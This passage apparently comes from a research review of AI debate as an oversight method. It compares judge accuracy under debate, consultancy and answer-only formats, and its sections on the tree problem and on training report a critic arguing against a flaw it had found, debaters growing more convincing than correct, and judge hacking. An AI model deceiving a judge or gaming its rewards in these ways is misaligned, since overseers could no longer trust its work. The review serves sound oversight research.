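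|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, grids | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5, grids | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three rows, the critic is 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge nearly always checks for itself. In the bottom two rows, the critic is either no better than the judge or worse, and the judge checks less when it has a critic to read. In the short form of debate, gpt-oss-20B checked only 16% of the time and Qwen3-4B 25%.

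Both conditions hold in three pairings and both fail in two, so the comparison can't show whether either condition matters without the other. The three pairings that gained also have the most capable models and include all the grid puzzles. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their account a hypothesis.

The stronger-judge test is better evidence for the critic's advantage than the checking rates are, because it replaced the judge while keeping the solutions, the critic's position and the speeches the same. The gap between judge and critic narrowed, and the gain shrank. The checking rates come from one AI reviewer from the same family as one of the judges, and no human checked its labels. They also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often a judge checks when it is about to make a mistake.

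### A critic that found the flaw and denied it

One of the code problems, "Construct a tree", asks for a program that takes two numbers, n and s, and builds a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The sum is smallest when every point except the root hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n points and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the minimum is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1, or 5 for a tree of three points.

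The proposer's program rejected only sums smaller than n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it would print "Yes" and a tree whose sum is 5, when the correct output is "No". The program passed four of ten hidden tests.

In the answer-only baseline, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, tried one trivial case and approved the program. After the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sums did not match, and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues present this as an example of a judge checking a flaw that a critic pointed out.

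The full transcript does not quite support that description. The critic's official position was that the program was correct. While preparing its first speech, it worked out that the minimum was 2n − 1 and that the program might fail on n = 2 and s = 2. It then noted that it had been instructed to keep defending its position, and argued that the program was correct. These notes appear in the transcript before the speech, and the proposer answered the point about n = 2 in its next speech, so the judge could probably read them too. The judge ruled against both debaters.

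The successful example from the grid puzzles is similar. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input, but then dismissed this objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge returned to the point, found that none of the worked examples contained a second copy, and rejected the grid. In both cases the critic gave the judge something useful to check, but the critic's own verdict was wrong.

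Elasky and colleagues misdescribe the judge's mistake in their example of a judge that fails to check. A gpt-oss program was wrong, and the critic disagreed with it for false reasons, claiming that it would print 0 for an input of 0 and 12 for an input of 3. The program in the transcript gives the right answer in both cases and has a special line for 0. Elasky and colleagues write that the judge invented this line, but the judge had read the program correctly. The judge's mistake was to take the expected answer for a larger input from the formula it was supposed to be testing. The published summaries draw on the same AI review that produced the checking rates, which is a reason to treat those rates as rough.

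### Rebuttals made no difference

For the three judges that gained, verdicts with and without the speeches agreed 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. Speeches changed more of Qwen3-4B's verdicts, moving 104 from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but did not improve its score. On code with the larger Qwen pairing, dropping the speeches cut the text per problem from about 60,000 tokens to 31,000. Elasky and colleagues suggest that one critique is enough when the aim is only to label solutions, but they leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

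This matches Google DeepMind's finding that one round of debate did as well as three. Rebuttals may also add little in this format because the critics agreed with between 68% and 82% of solutions, which left nothing to rebut in those cases.

### The comparison with the answer alone

In their June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues published scores for every format, so debate can be compared with the answer-only baseline. They also added 721 to 745 olympiad mathematics problems per pairing, marked by their final answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

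| Task and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy | Debate minus answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
| Grids, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.8 | +15.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.1 | +17.2 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
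| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

The update's summary reports gains in five of eight pairings and no effect in "the other two", which leaves one pairing unaccounted for. Later figures from the same team show significant gains over consultancy in five pairings and none in the other three.

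On mathematics, whether debate helps depends on the baseline. Compared with consultancy, debate helped all three judges, though the gain for Qwen3-4B was not significant. Compared with the answer alone, it helped one judge, made no difference to another and may have harmed the third. The two comparisons differ because consultancy lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points relative to the answer alone. From reading transcripts, Elasky and colleagues found that a proposer's one-sided defence often led judges to agree with a wrong answer. For Qwen3.5-35B, debate scored 15.5 points higher than consultancy, but 10.6 of those points only recover what consultancy had lost.

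The update gives no margins of error for the mathematics differences against the answer alone. Comparable differences on code, which were measured on more problems, have margins of 2 to 4 points, so the +4.9 and −5.0 may be real but aren't certain. The short form of debate did a little better than full debate for both Qwen judges. Compared with the answer alone, it was 6.8 points higher for Qwen3.5-35B, level for Qwen3-4B and 2.3 points lower for gpt-oss-20B.

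The way the mathematics problems are marked also limits what they show. In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The original version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes correct answers reached through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published too recently for the models to have memorised. A critic that objects to such a step is marked wrong if the final number is right. Results marked this way can't show the full value of debate, because finding a flaw in the argument doesn't establish that the answer is wrong.

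Debate beats both baselines on grid puzzles and, for the larger Qwen pairing, on code. On grid puzzles, the share of solutions marked wrongly fell from 24% with the answer alone to 8% with debate for Gemini 3 Flash, from 37% to 19% for Opus 4.5, and from 22% to 12% for Qwen3.5-35B. These gains are larger than any in school mathematics or in the closed tasks that Google DeepMind tested. The code result again depends on the judge and its instructions. Debate's 17-point lead over the answer alone fell to 10 points with simpler instructions, and to 4 or 5 points with the stronger judge.

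An earlier experiment, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026, found the opposite. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons on code and an older set of grid puzzles, and showing judges only the proposed answers worked at least as well as either. Their judges, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, were also weaker than their debaters. In one format, two proposers each submitted a program and argued about both. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that when judges saw two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judges assumed one debater must be right.

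Elasky and colleagues later blamed faulty marking for much of the rise in false approvals on code. They reviewed the original benchmark and found at least one flaw in 57% of its tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of the range. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test only accepted nine, so a judge who approved a program that followed the instructions was marked wrong. The later experiments also used harder problems, mostly stronger models and a single proposer. Any of these changes could explain the better results.

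### Is the score fair, and is this a debate?

Julian Michael, the lead author of the 2023 hidden-passage study, raised two objections in a comment on the post. One was that macro-F1 may favour debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that split their verdicts more evenly between approval and rejection. Suppose half of all solutions are right and two judges guess at random, one approving half the solutions and the other approving 90%. Both are 50% accurate, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.40. (Michael, who was unsure which kind of F1 the authors meant, put the lower figure at 0.18.) If consultancy merely makes judges more likely to approve solutions, debate could score higher without helping them tell right solutions from wrong ones.

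In reply, the authors calculated what random guessing would score at the observed approval rates. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge approved 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Guessing randomly at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point. The actual difference was 14 points.

They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, a measure used to assess medical tests:

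J = share of right solutions approved − share of wrong solutions approved

A judge that guesses has a J of zero, however often it approves solutions. In the table of 1,000 solutions, the judge in consultancy approves 95% of correct solutions and 61% of wrong ones, so J is 0.34. In debate it approves 95% and 33%, so J is 0.62. The next table gives the published changes in balanced accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. The corresponding changes in J are twice as large.

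| Task and judge | Change in accuracy | Change in J |
|---|---|---|
| Grids, Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +28.0 |
| Grids, Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +26.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +28.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (not significant) | +2.2 (not significant) |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +11.6 |
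| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (not significant) | +4.6 (not significant) |

The same five pairings gain over consultancy on both measures, so Michael's objection changes how large the gains look but does not overturn the comparison. On mathematics, a gain of 15.5 points of macro-F1 for Qwen3.5-35B amounts to 2.5 more correct verdicts per hundred. One of the reply's examples is also wrong. According to the reply, Opus 4.5 always agreed with the consultant and so had a macro-F1 of 0.378. A judge who always agreed would score that, but the authors' own table gives Opus 4.5 a score of 0.615. More importantly, the reply compares debate only with consultancy, so the comparison with the answer alone on mathematics still rests on macro-F1.

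Michael also objected that a critic who may agree is not an adversary, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Unlike the original proposal, the instructions here tell both participants they can win together if the solution is right and the critic agrees.

The researchers acknowledge that their format is not adversarial. They chose it partly for a fair comparison with open consultancy, since neither format makes a model argue for an answer it rejects. They plan to train models in both cooperative and competitive versions. Training may change how critics behave, and *debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the concern that on questions that are hard to verify, models will improve faster at being compelling than at being accurate.

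*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which models argued for assigned answers about what a short function would output, and people who could not program judged which answer was right. The judges could see the function and got 80% right after debates in both pilots, compared with 100% and 90% after consultancy, though each figure covers only ten verdicts. The team dropped the project mainly because the models argued so badly for wrong answers that even a lone consultant rarely fooled anyone. Letting a critic choose its side avoids that problem, but the experiment then tests whether a second opinion from a stronger model helps, not whether competition would expose a model that is trying to deceive.

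### When the judge follows the critic

For the three judges that gained in the May paper, the score after a debate was within about 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got almost the same labels by using the critic's verdicts and ignoring the judge. In the June update, judges' recall on code, a measure of how many solutions they marked correctly, was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although they had been instructed to verify the solution themselves.

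That is hard to reconcile with the 98% checking rate for Qwen3.5-35B in debates on code. One explanation is that a judge can trace a program at length and still look only where the critic pointed. "Rubber stamping" may also be too strong a term. A judge who always copied the critic would never be right when the critic was wrong, but these judges judged roughly half of the solutions correctly in those cases. Critics also tend to make mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would often have failed without help. Measuring the critic's influence would require the same judge's answer-only verdicts on those problems, which the update does not include.

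If judges do defer to the critic, its verdict is much like private information. The judge can read the whole program, unlike the story in the QuALITY experiments, which was hidden from the judge. But a stronger model's opinion that the program is wrong is evidence the judge could not have produced, and the judge can use it without understanding the fault. Similarly, a judge told only that a better mathematician thinks 8,051 is not prime has to decide whether to trust the mathematician, while a judge told that it equals 83 × 97 can check by multiplying.

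Critics in these experiments gave the judge both arguments it could check and their own verdicts. In the tree problem, the judge used a point it could check and ignored the critic's verdict. The overall scores can't show how often this happened, because a judge who follows a good argument will usually reach the same verdict as one who trusts a good critic.

An experiment could separate the effect of the critic's verdict from the effect of its reasons by showing some judges only the word "agree" or "disagree" and showing others the reasons as well. Elasky and colleagues have not reported such an experiment. In the gpt-oss transcript, however, the critic opened with only the word "disagree". If other gpt-oss debates opened the same way, the judge's low checking rate in the short form of debate would be less surprising, since the critic had made no specific claim to check. A critic that sometimes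 lied would make a harder test, because the judge could no longer succeed by copying its verdicts and would have to rely on its reasons.

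## Science claims judged by people and by language models

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported how people and language models judge debates about facts when the debaters are assigned their sides. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 pairs of claims, ten pairs on each of ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The topics include bioprinted organs, exascale computing (machines that perform a billion billion calculations a second) and mirror life. The study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

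The study withheld no text from the judges, so the debaters' advantage was mainly that they knew more. Carro and colleagues describe their questions as structurally simple. The questions are difficult because of their specialist content, not because they require long chains of reasoning.

### Measuring beliefs before the debate

Each topic has a true general statement and a false one. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that people have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false one is that nobody has done so reliably. Participants first picked one of the two statements. Carro and colleagues call those who picked the true one "grounded" and the others "erroneous".

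Participants then chose between two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false claim is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up after deciding that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will naturally prefer the false claim. Participants chose again after reading three rounds of debate about the pair, with up to 100 words per debater in each round.

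Each person answers before and after the debate, which shows how many wrong answers the debate corrects and how many right answers people abandon. To measure both, Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of participants whose first answers were right and wrong, and they randomly removed some responses when one group was too large. The starting accuracy therefore depends partly on their choices, so the gain in accuracy is not an estimate of how much the general public would improve.

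The instructions required each debater to argue from the general statement that matched its side, so that the two would not drift towards the same position. For example, the debater on the false side of the airliner question had to maintain that reliable supersonic flight did not exist.

### People's verdicts

Besides the main debate group and a consultancy group, two more groups read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. The table shows their answers before that discussion. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

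| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main debate group's gain of 16 points is statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). The 95% interval for the gain, calculated from the counts, is about 7 to 26 points. The 2.5-point loss after consultancy has an interval from a 17-point loss to a 12-point gain.

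The debate group's accuracy started 10 points below the consultancy group's and finished 9 points above it. The intervals for final accuracy overlap considerably, at about 47% to 67% for debate and 38% to 60% for consultancy. The case for debate over consultancy therefore depends on how much each group changed, and debate's low start makes its change look larger. The groups' different mixes of prior beliefs explain only a little of the starting difference. Among participants with erroneous prior beliefs, accuracy began at 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group, perhaps by chance.

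Debate corrected 35% of the wrong answers and made 11% of the right ones wrong. A group that starts with unlucky guesses will tend to improve when it answers again, but if people were only guessing again, right and wrong answers would change at about the same rate. At the observed rates, a group starting at 51.25% would have gained about 12 points.

The other two debate groups did start near 50%, and gained 11 and 4 points. Neither gain was significant on its own. When all three groups are pooled, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with an interval of about 5 to 16. This is a better estimate than the 16 points in the paper's abstract because it doesn't depend only on the group that started lowest.

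Pay may also have contributed to the difference between the debate and consultancy results. Participants earned an average of £16.93 an hour in the main debate group and £11.48 in the consultancy group, so the debate group may have read more carefully.

Combining verdicts improved accuracy further. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussion among people after a debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), as one would expect if the useful facts had come from the debaters.

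### The models' verdicts

Eight models judged the same debates. They had no assigned beliefs, and each chose between the two specific claims before and after reading. The last two columns are again calculated from published percentages, which are not available for the three small open models at the bottom.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers spoiled |
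|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 | 18% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 | – | – |

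Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and the evidence for that is weak. It changed 15 of its 198 verdicts, 13 of them for the better. Each pair of claims appears twice, with the debaters' arguments in opposite orders. Some of those changes therefore probably concern the same claim, but the significance test counts them separately.

The five larger models started with 85% to 93% of their answers correct, while people started near 50%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did.

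Across the pooled human results, debate corrected 35% of people's wrong answers and made 16% of their right answers wrong. At those rates, debate improves a judge's accuracy only if it starts below about 69%, and a judge that starts at 85% loses about 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85% and lost 6. Well-informed people would probably lose less than 8 points, because someone who knows the answer is harder to mislead than someone who guessed it. Still, the contrast between people and models in the paper's title arises partly because the models already knew the answers and the people didn't.

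The small open models started with lower accuracy than the large models, so they had more room to improve, but their accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points. They could not weigh the arguments well enough to benefit from them, and much of the drop came from a preference for whichever argument appeared first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

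The instructions may also have made the models worse judges. The published prompt for the final verdict limits the judge to its prior belief and the debate, and excludes general knowledge. A model with information about Concorde is therefore supposed to ignore its best evidence. The prompt for the first answer had no such restriction, so the comparison between the two answers is less fair than it looks.

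### Models told what to believe

Carro and colleagues also assigned the models prior beliefs to bring their starting points closer to people's. For half the verdicts, the judge's instructions gave the true general statement as its prior belief, and for the other half they gave the false one.

| Judge | All verdicts | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
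| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% → 53.8% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% → 60.9% | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1% → 51.3% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1% → 43.8% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2% → 39.8% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

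Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly overall, and Qwen got significantly worse. Debate strengthened whichever belief the instructions had assigned to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its effects on the two halves nearly cancelled out.

The model judges now start with accuracies similar to those of the human judges, but for a different reason. A person who has never heard of Concorde lacks a fact, whereas GPT-5.2 has the fact but has been instructed to answer as if it were false, and to change its mind if the debate gives strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed results may partly reflect how models handle these conflicting instructions. The same team had already cautioned in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that a model may be a poor substitute for a human judge where prior beliefs matter.

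With the open models, the researchers also tried giving the judge a detailed persona and altering its internal activations to resemble those of a chosen character. Debate did not help significantly with any of these methods.

### Did people learn facts or reason better?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The debate about American aviation policy shows how a debater can supply it. In the first round, one debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while the other wrote that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973.

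The first debater's reasoning is poor, because by its own dates the ban came three years before the passenger service it supposedly constrained. But a reader who learns that Concorde carried passengers no longer has a reason to accept the false claim, which assumes that no such aircraft existed. Someone who had never heard of Concorde could not have worked out that it existed by studying the two claims more carefully.

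Another group of 89 people read a debate about one pair of claims and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. After the policy debate, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original pair before the debate. The interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so the improvement may be due to chance. If it is real, it supports the explanation that debates help by giving people facts. Knowing that Concorde carried passengers helps with both questions, while spotting a weak argument about the ban doesn't help with the question about the accident.

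The correction rates also suggest that people lacked facts more than they resisted them. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in both groups (13 of 36 from erroneous participants and 6 of 18 from grounded ones). If false general beliefs had made people resist the evidence, debate should have corrected a smaller share of the erroneous participants' wrong answers. The groups are small, but erroneous participants probably improved more overall (from 20% to 44%) mainly because they had more mistakes to correct.

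The human gain still involved some reasoning, because participants could not check either debater's facts and had to decide which account was more believable. Consultancy corrected 41% of wrong answers, slightly more than the 35% for debate, but it also turned 44% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 11% for debate. People seem to have picked up facts from both protocols, but the second debater added protection against false claims by giving people a rival account to weigh them against.

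Carro and colleagues did not include a group that read only a neutral list of the relevant facts, or one that read both the list and the debate, so their data cannot fully separate the effect of receiving the facts from the effect of the debaters' reasoning.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing this kind of debate. In the study, 80 people in five groups of 16 judged claims written to fool readers. People were right 59% of the time unaided, 73% with ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and 74% with a one-sided explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages. A fourth group read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, which resembles a debate without rebuttals.

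| Help given | Claims ChatGPT's one-sided explanation got right | Claims it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Case for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides were less likely to be misled by its mistakes, but they did not do significantly better than people who read the passages. Adding ChatGPT's one-sided explanation to the passages did not help significantly either. These results support the idea that debate helps by delivering information to the judge, though no group saw the passages together with both sides' arguments. ChatGPT was also a weak advocate in 2023, and when asked to argue both sides, it sometimes argued for the same answer twice.

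Later studies suggest that being able to see the evidence matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely on the AI more and notice fewer of its errors. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people given explanations that pointed to particular parts of visible evidence were no more likely to follow wrong advice than people given no explanation.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Shorter replies, a stated intention to persuade and presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference. The result shows that the content of the arguments mattered, but not whether the facts or the reasoning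 mattered, because the instruction removed both. The AI also always argued against the theory, so people never had to choose between two AIs.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

People may resist facts more when they already hold strong views. According to Quanta Magazine, the original debate proposal came with a warning that people tend to believe what they want to hear. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

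As in the later study, judges gave a verdict before and after the exchange. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them over three rounds. Unlike Opus 4.5, GPT-4o could cite web sources that the judges could not open. The experiment therefore partly tests the effect of withholding sources, and it cannot isolate the effect of what the debaters knew from training. GPT-4o had also expanded the search snippets that served as sources, so it may have added some of the evidence itself.

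| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The abstract's figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics are debate's advantage over consultancy, and the 4.7-point advantage is not statistically significant. The 15.2-point advantage is large mainly because consultancy misled mainstream judges. When they were initially right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5% stayed right, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

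Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results by whether the consultant was right, which helps explain the average. In their combined figures, judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% with an untruthful one. Judges did better with a truthful AI working alone than with a debate, where they were right 70% of the time. When nobody challenged the consultant, judges accepted falsehoods nearly as readily as facts.

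Prior belief seems to have mattered less than the recruitment suggests, since mainstream judges were only 2 points more accurate than sceptics at the start. One claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, and an opinion about vaccines is little help in judging whether that is true. By contrast, Carro and colleagues chose the general statement in their study to make one specific answer more likely, and the grounded participants in the main debate group began 42 points ahead.

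A judge's confidence in the specific answer may matter more. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence, compared with 33.3% of those held with high confidence. Carro and colleagues found that less confident people gained about 4 points more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Debate may therefore be better at filling gaps in knowledge than at changing settled opinions.

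Differences between the judges also weaken the comparison with consultancy. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were perhaps more careful. Their accuracy before each debate was only about 2 points higher than the full group's before consultancy, so they did not know much more about the claims. They may still have been better at weighing arguments.

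The results with model judges seem more favourable to debate than those in the later study. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%, about the same as people. GPT-4o did better when it took on the background and beliefs of a human participant, reaching 78.5% if the debaters had that background information and 77.3% if they didn't. Every kind of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, by 19 points in Qwen's case, but in most of these comparisons the consultant was wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues report only that debate sometimes improved on Qwen's direct answers.

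## Training debaters on problems the judge can read in full

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a judge chose correctly after reading a finished exchange. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, using the judge's verdicts as rewards over many thousands of problems. The most important test of such training is whether the model's own answers improve and keep improving as it continues.

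The proposer can improve even when the judge makes many mistakes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, notes that the proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's does not, as long as the judge's scores are informative on average. If right solutions score somewhat higher than wrong ones, training will favour them.

A judge who does well on a test can also fail badly in training. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. One solution in a thousand has some unusual feature, and the judge approves 95% of the wrong solutions that have it. A test on ordinary solutions would barely show the problem. But a model that happens to produce the feature in training will be approved more often for using it than for being right, so training will make the feature common. This is judge hacking, which means getting the judge's approval by exploiting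 its errors instead of being right. The usual sign is that reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls.

The baselines also change, and debate now has to beat a proposer trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. When the judge is a language model, researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The ceiling is the accuracy the proposer reaches when it is rewarded for matching the true answers, which requires already knowing them.

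### Trained debaters and a hidden story

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to find that training debaters makes the judge more accurate, but its judge could not read the story being debated. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on QuALITY questions. At each of a debater's turns, they generated two speeches, continued the debate from each one to the end, and recorded how confident the judge was in that debater's side. They then trained the model to be more likely to give the speech that led to higher confidence.

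The debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 questions. Consultants given similar training also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but it did not become more accurate.

By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start, while the consultants quoted fewer. Replying to the opponent seems to have contributed little, since judges were right 77% of the time with debate, averaged over training, and 75% with double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's case. The debaters, Llama 3 8B models, were also much less capable than the GPT-4 model that judged them, so access to the story was nearly their only advantage. Training seems mainly to have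 improved how well they conveyed text the judge couldn't see, which would be little use to a judge who already had it. Each debater also defended an assigned answer, so the study could not show whether debate training improves the answers a model would choose for itself.

### Training on a judge's verdicts without a critic

Training on a judge's verdicts alone can raise approval without improving accuracy, even when the judge can read the whole problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K word problems, with each model judging its own answers. The answer format left little room for reasoning, so the 4-billion-parameter model solved only about 21% of the problems. Training raised the share of answers that the judge approved from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. With judges from other model families added, a panel of three that had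 to agree unanimously still approved 55% of the wrong answers.

Zhou found a remedy that needs no opponent. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the proposed one, it approved 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its instructions merely told it to recompute the solution. A judge who works independently and accepts only a matching answer will approve a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Therefore

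share of wrong answers approved ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problems. A judge that solves two thirds of them would reject many correct answers it could not find itself, and a model trained on those verdicts would learn to match the judge, including its mistakes. Debate is more interesting for problems where the judge could not produce the answer but could check it with help.

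*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 pairings of small models and judges on GSM8K. The judges' approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. With one 1-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When the reward depended on the true answers instead of a judge, the larger of the two trained models gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, which suggests that the judges had held it back. The smaller model still made no clear gain.

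A judge model with 7 billion parameters approved a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. The judge had all the information it needed to notice the error, and a critic could have pointed it out in one line.

### Nested best-of-N: a cheaper trial of debate training

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training, as Google DeepMind's 2024 comparison had, but selected samples by the judge's scores. The aim was to find out which forms of debate are worth a full training run.

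In nested best-of-N, the proposer writes a pool of solutions to each problem, and the critic writes a pool of critiques for each solution. The judge reads every pair of solution and critique and estimates the probability that the solution is right. For each solution, the critic picks the critique that lowers this score the most. The proposer then picks the solution that scores highest when paired with the critic's chosen critique.

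The table gives an invented example with three solutions and three critiques of each.

| Solution | Score with no critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average with a critique | Lowest with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B: wrong but polished | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C: wrong and careless | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

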